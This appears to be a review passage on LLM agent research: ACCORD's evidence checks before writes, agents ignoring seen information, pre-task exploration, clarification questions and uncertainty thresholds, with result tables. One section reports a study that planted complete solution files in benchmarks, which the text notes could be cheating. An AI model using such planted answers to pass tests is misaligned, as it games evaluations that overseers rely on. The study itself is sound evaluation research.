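CLIPS also needs a complete formal description of the environment and a list of possible goals short enough to check one by one. The researchers scored sentences with older OpenAI models because these gave more spread-out probabilities. This may explain why their calculation helped when Qiu and colleagues' RSA layer did not, since the listener in that study was probably already overconfident. Separate inference is most practical when the possible goals are few and the rules are known, as they might be for a robot that fetches parts in a workshop.

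### Looking things up before acting

The helper in the gem puzzle sees the whole grid, but an agent working in someone's email and shopping accounts sees only what it looks up. Jiang, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *ACCORD*, studied how such agents go wrong when they take an action that changes something, which the researchers call a *write*. Placing an order and deleting an email are both writes. They distinguish two kinds of failure:

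- *Incomplete*: the agent never fetched the information it needed. A user wants a payment card deleted from every app, for example, and the agent deletes it from one without checking the others.
- *Overlooked*: the agent had already fetched the information, but its action contradicts it. The fact may be many steps back or buried in a long response.

The researchers examined 30 failed runs by GPT-5-mini on each of two benchmarks. On AppWorld, which simulates nine everyday apps, they found 11 incomplete failures, 10 overlooked ones and 9 with other causes, such as faulty logic. On ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores, they found 8 incomplete failures, 20 overlooked ones and 2 others. The ALFWorld count of overlooked failures is probably too high, because a script labelled a run "overlooked" if the agent had seen the objects it needed and still didn't finish. That label would include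 an agent that ran out of time while carrying the right plate.

#### The check before each write

ACCORD puts a second agent between the main agent and the apps:

1. The main agent proposes a write.
2. The checking agent quotes each requirement in the user's instruction word for word. It also lists what the main agent has assumed, such as which John the user meant or that the shopping cart was empty.
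3. It looks for evidence in the record of the run so far and fetches anything missing with calls that only read.
4. If the evidence contradicts the proposed action, the checking agent blocks it, and the main agent tries again with the evidence (or directions for obtaining it) in view. Otherwise the action goes ahead.

The checking agent is supposed to pass on evidence and never its own opinion, but one worked example in its prompt doesn't quite follow this rule. In the example, four people are splitting a $120 dinner and the main agent is about to send $50 instead of $30. The sample reply tells the main agent to "recalculate the per-person share", which reveals that the checking agent thinks the amount is wrong.

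This check is surprisingly literal, because the prompt forbids paraphrase and contains nothing about why the user chose those words. In the researchers' main example, a user asks an agent to order the items on an emailed checklist, and the cart already contains three other items from earlier browsing. The researchers call the request underspecified, but a literal listener who looked in the cart would get it right. Some of ACCORD's benefit therefore comes from comparing clear words with the facts.

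#### What the prompts and the check contributed

ACCORD also adds instructions to the main agent's prompt to explore its surroundings before it starts and to inspect actual content instead of guessing. The researchers tested these two instructions separately with GPT-5-mini on AppWorld's normal tasks and, for most configurations, on a harder set.

| Configuration | Normal tasks completed | Harder tasks completed |
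|---|---|---|
| No additions | 63.7% | 42.0% |
| Prompt to explore first | 61.9% | – |
| Prompt to inspect content | 69.6% | 54.2% |
| Both prompts | 72.0% | 60.4% |
| Both prompts and the check | 78.0% | 62.6% |

The normal set has 168 tasks, so the agent solved only three fewer when it explored first, a difference that could easily be chance. Jiang and colleagues suggest that exploring first doesn't help much because the agent doesn't yet know which action it will have to justify, and the useful facts are far back in its context by the time it acts.

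The prompts account for more of the gain than the check, which the researchers present as the central part of the method. On the normal tasks, the two prompts added 8.3 points and the check another 6.0. On the harder tasks, the prompts added 18.4 points and the check only 2.2. The researchers didn't test the check without the prompts, so it might have added more on its own. But for a developer with little time, the prompts are the better place to start.

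The full method also helped stronger models:

| Model | Normal tasks, alone | Normal tasks, with ACCORD | Harder tasks, alone | Harder tasks, with ACCORD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.1% | 92.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 71.4% | 81.5% | 63.1% | 69.8% |

On ALFWorld, a version of the method that summarises the current state before each action raised the success rates of both GPT-5-mini and Qwen3.5-27B by 7.4 percentage points, or eight more of the 109 tasks.

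Self-criticism without new evidence made GPT-5-mini worse. Using a method called Self-Refine, the model reviewed and refined each write action before carrying it out. Its score fell from 63.7% to 60.1% on the normal AppWorld tasks, from 42.0% to 40.1% on the harder ones, and from 70.6% to 62.4% on ALFWorld. In these runs, the model often made a wrong assumption about the apps and then confidently rejected an action because of it.

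#### What this implies about prompts and tools

Every configuration had the same apps and could make the same calls to read them, so the prompts gave the agent no new abilities. They were meant to get it to use the ones it had. With the full method, read-only calls rose from 70.4% to 82.7% of all calls on the normal tasks. By its tenth write, the agent had made about 40 read-only calls, compared with 24 without the additions.

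A prompt that works in this way would not help an agent without tools. If an experiment found that a prompt helped only when a tool was available, the agent could appear to be reasoning better about the speaker when it had only used the tool more. The experimenters would need to count tool calls in each condition to tell the difference. They would also need to know what the tool returns. A look-up in AppWorld shows what is in the cart, whereas the block-building exploration tool probably shows whether a move brings the structure closer to a hidden target.

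### Agents that see useful information and ignore it

Making an agent read more helps only if it uses what it finds. Engländer, Althammer and colleagues (*Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, April 2026) tested this by leaving complete solutions where agents would come across them. In two benchmarks of computer work, they put the solution in a file called solution.sh in the agent's working folder. In AppWorld, they added a command whose description said it returned the complete solution to the task. The table shows how often OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b saw the solution and how often it used or opened it.

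| Benchmark | Saw that the solution existed | Used or opened it |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench (command-line tasks) | 81.2% | 37.1% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 98.2% | 17.4% |
| AppWorld | 97.5% | 0.5% |

A judge model that read the agents' written reasoning found no case of suspicion about such a file and few in which the agent said it preferred its own approach. Agents might have had good reasons to leave the file alone, since it could be a trap or a form of cheating. In 78% of the AppWorld runs where gpt-oss-120b saw the command and didn't use it, its reasoning never mentioned the command. Written reasoning can leave things out, so this doesn't rule out deliberate avoidance. However, use on Terminal-Bench rose from 37% to 53% when a message at the moment of discovery asked the agent to consider whether anything it had seen was relevant.

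More reasoning also helped. On Terminal-Bench, the model used the solution in 11% of runs at low reasoning effort and 37% at high effort. Adding a dedicated file editor improved success on the software repairs but made agents less likely to open a solution they had seen, perhaps because they went straight to editing.

The wording of the prompt also mattered. With a basic prompt, gpt-oss-120b used the planted solution in 23% of Terminal-Bench runs. An instruction to explore first raised this to 29%, and an instruction to investigate every file it found raised it to 37%. The last prompt also gave the best results on tasks without planted solutions, 44.5% compared with 40.0%. Jiang and colleagues likewise found that telling an agent to inspect content is more useful than telling it to explore. On AppWorld, they found that exploring first lowered the result by 1.8 points, while Engländer and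 colleagues found a gain of 1.9. Both differences are small, and the studies used different models.

A planted solution is an artificial test because it doesn't help the agent understand what the user meant, and the study didn't include the strongest closed models. Its results are still a reason not to assume that an agent has taken a fact into account just because the fact appears in its record.

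### Exploring before the task arrives

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, separate exploration from the task completely. In their method, published in May 2026 and called Explore-then-Act, an agent first spends up to 100 steps looking around with no task. It writes a summary of what it found, and the summary goes into the prompt when the task arrives. The researchers measured the quality of exploration as

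coverage = checkpoints discovered / all checkpoints

where a checkpoint is something a good explorer should find, such as a room, an object or a rule about what an action does.

To isolate the value of the summary, the study used different models to explore but the same small model, Qwen3-4B, to carry out the tasks. The table gives averages over household chores, simulated science experiments and a crafting game.

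| Explorer | Coverage | Change in Qwen3-4B's success |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 28.5% | −2.2 points |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 30.9% | −1.7 points |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.3% | +2.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 89.5% | +8.6 points |

A poor summary led to worse results than no summary. On the household chores, even a trained explorer lowered success when it had only ten steps. This kind of exploration is therefore a bad idea for a weak model with few steps to spend.

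Training can improve exploration, depending on what it rewards. Training that rewarded only completed tasks reduced Qwen3-4B's coverage from 28.5% to 18.8%. Ye and colleagues instead gave one exploration exercise for every five tasks and rewarded coverage in those exercises. The resulting model completed 77.2% of tasks without exploring first and 79.5% when it did, compared with 73.9% and 73.5% for the model trained only on tasks. More than half of the improvement appeared without any exploration phase. The exploration-trained model also repeated the same action much less often in its failed runs.

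Since the agent explores before it knows the task, it can't search for whatever a particular instruction leaves out. The exploration steps are easier to justify if the agent will work in the same place many times and can reuse the summary.

### Asking the user

ACCORD can't handle a preference that the user never wrote down, because its checking agent can't contact the user and approves an action when it can't tell whether the action is right. *LHAW*, published in February 2026, measures how much a question can recover. It deletes one or two pieces of information from complete tasks and runs agents on the result, with and without a tool for asking a simulated user. The simulated user knows the full task but answers only questions about the missing pieces.

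The table shows results for 100 such tasks from MCP-Atlas, a benchmark of work with many software tools. A task counts as a success if at least one of three attempts succeeded, so a user who gets only one attempt should expect a lower success rate.

| Model | Attempts with a question | Success without asking | Success with asking allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 73% | 47% | 78% |
| GPT-5.2 | 97% | 42% | 74% |
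| Gemini 3 Pro | 63% | 46% | 72% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 73% | 39% | 71% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 50% | 44% | 65% |

With the complete instructions, these models succeeded on 87% to 100% of the tasks, so questions recovered more than half of the loss for most of them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both gained 32 points, but GPT-5.2 needed roughly two and a half times as many questions.

Questions helped much more when a task was missing a constraint, such as a limit or a date range, than when it was missing background context. Without asking, Opus succeeded on 37% of the tasks with a missing constraint, and asking added 41 percentage points. When context was missing, it succeeded on 92% without asking, and questions added nothing. Only about a dozen tasks were missing context, but the result fits the idea that a model should infer context and ask about constraints.

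The researchers found that replacing a detail with a vague phrase such as "the file" could hurt an agent's performance more than deleting it, because the agent often made a confident wrong assumption. How readily agents asked questions also varied with the type of work. On software repairs, Sonnet asked in only 11% of attempts and gained nothing, while GPT-5.2 asked in 81% and improved from 69% to 91%.

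#### What one more question is worth

A sentence about the user's availability can change how often a model asks questions. The researchers tried three such sentences with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the MCP-Atlas tasks and measured how much more partial credit the model earned when it could ask.

| What the prompt says about the user | Questions asked | Gain in partial credit |
|---|---|---|
| Is waiting in a live session to answer | 266 | 25.6 points |
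| Is doing other work but can answer | 241 | 23.8 points |
| Nothing | 186 | 23.3 points |
| Is very busy, so interrupt only to prevent a factual failure | 124 | 16.7 points |

Compared with the prompt about a very busy user, the prompt without this detail led to 62 more questions and 6.6 more points, or about 0.11 points per additional question. The prompt about a live session led to another 80 questions but only 2.3 more points, or 0.03 per additional question. The first 62 additional questions therefore added several times as many points each as the next 80.

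The value of a single question can be calculated when the costs are known. In the example with two red doors, the helper expects 13.2 moves if it acts without asking. If it asks which gem the partner wants, it can choose the west door for blue and the east door for green:

0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 12 = 10.8

The answer saves 2.4 moves on average, so the helper should ask the question when asking takes fewer moves than that. CLIPS can't ask questions, which Zhi-Xuan and colleagues left to future work.

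#### Training a model to ask informative questions

Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, train a separate small model, the clarifier, to decide when to ask and what. In their June 2026 method, the ideal question has the highest *expected information gain*:

gain(Q) = H(G | x) − E[H(G | x, Q, A)]

H measures uncertainty, G is the user's goal, x is the conversation so far, and A is the answer to question Q. E is the average over the possible answers. In the door example, the probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 give 0.97 bits of uncertainty, and the answer to "Which gem?" removes all of it.

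Nobody can compute this average for every goal a real user might have. During training, the researchers therefore measure how much a question and its answer raise the probability the model gives to the text of the true goal. The reward is zero for asking nothing and negative for a question that only adds confusion. The simulated user gives information only in response to specific questions, so the clarifier can't earn a reward with vague ones.

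The researchers tested the clarifier with five agents on simulated customer service for a shop and an airline. They report that it raised average success from 23.6% to 27.3% and added 0.3 steps per task. (The five agents' individual results give an average gain of 3.4 points, not 3.7.) An untrained clarifier with more than four times as many parameters asked twice as often and lowered the average slightly, to 23.0%. When the researchers varied the maximum number of questions the trained clarifier could ask for one agent, success peaked at a moderate limit and then levelled off or fell.

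These gains are small because clearer instructions could not have helped much. When the researchers gave one of the agents the user's complete intention at the start, its success rate rose only from 15.4% to 18.0%, and with the trained clarifier it reached 17.8%. Most of its failures therefore had causes other than unclear instructions. A more capable agent might benefit more from the answers, and the two DeepSeek models, the strongest agents tested, improved the most.

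Information gain is also an imperfect target. If both doors had led equally quickly to both gems, asking which gem the partner wanted would still have gained 0.97 bits, but the answer wouldn't have changed the helper's action. Deng and colleagues recognise that a working system would also have to weigh the benefit of a question against the burden on the user.

#### Asking above a threshold

*Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) presents a simpler rule that needs no training. It is designed for commercial models that return only text, without the probabilities that a system like CLIPS relies on. At each step, the prompt asks the model for two numbers from 0 to 1. *Action confidence* is how sure the model is that its next action will help, and *request uncertainty* is how much the user seems to have left out. If request uncertainty reaches a set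 threshold, the program asks the user a question instead of carrying out the action.

A single confidence rating would not distinguish between two situations that call for different responses. A model may be unsure because a shop sells forty similar shirts, in which case it should keep looking, or because the user never gave a size, in which case it should ask. The rule also takes the decision to ask away from the model. That could help a model like GPT-5.1, which rated its confidence sensibly in Bila and colleagues' block game but almost never asked.

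Matsnev tested the rule with five models on shopping and household tasks, half of them deliberately underspecified. The measure was F1, which combines the share of questions that were necessary with the share of underspecified tasks that prompted one:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

On the household tasks, the new method's average F1 was 73% higher than that of a single confidence rating, and 36% higher than that of a single rating that the model could look back on at later steps. It had the best F1 for all five models on the shopping tasks and for four of the five on the household tasks.

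These are relative improvements, and a model that asks too much can still get a fairly high F1. With half the tasks underspecified, a model that asked about every task would have a precision of 0.5 and a recall of 1, for an F1 of 0.67. A developer should therefore check how often the rule makes the model interrupt users whose instructions were complete.

The threshold for request uncertainty also needs testing. In the block game, asking is better than guessing when the chance of a correct guess is below 75%, but the threshold shouldn't simply be set to 0.25, because the rating describes how incomplete the request seems. A builder working for Pragmatic Pia can be certain of the colour even when she leaves it out. A developer could run the model on tasks with known answers, add up the penalties for its mistakes and questions at several thresholds, and choose the threshold with the lowest total.
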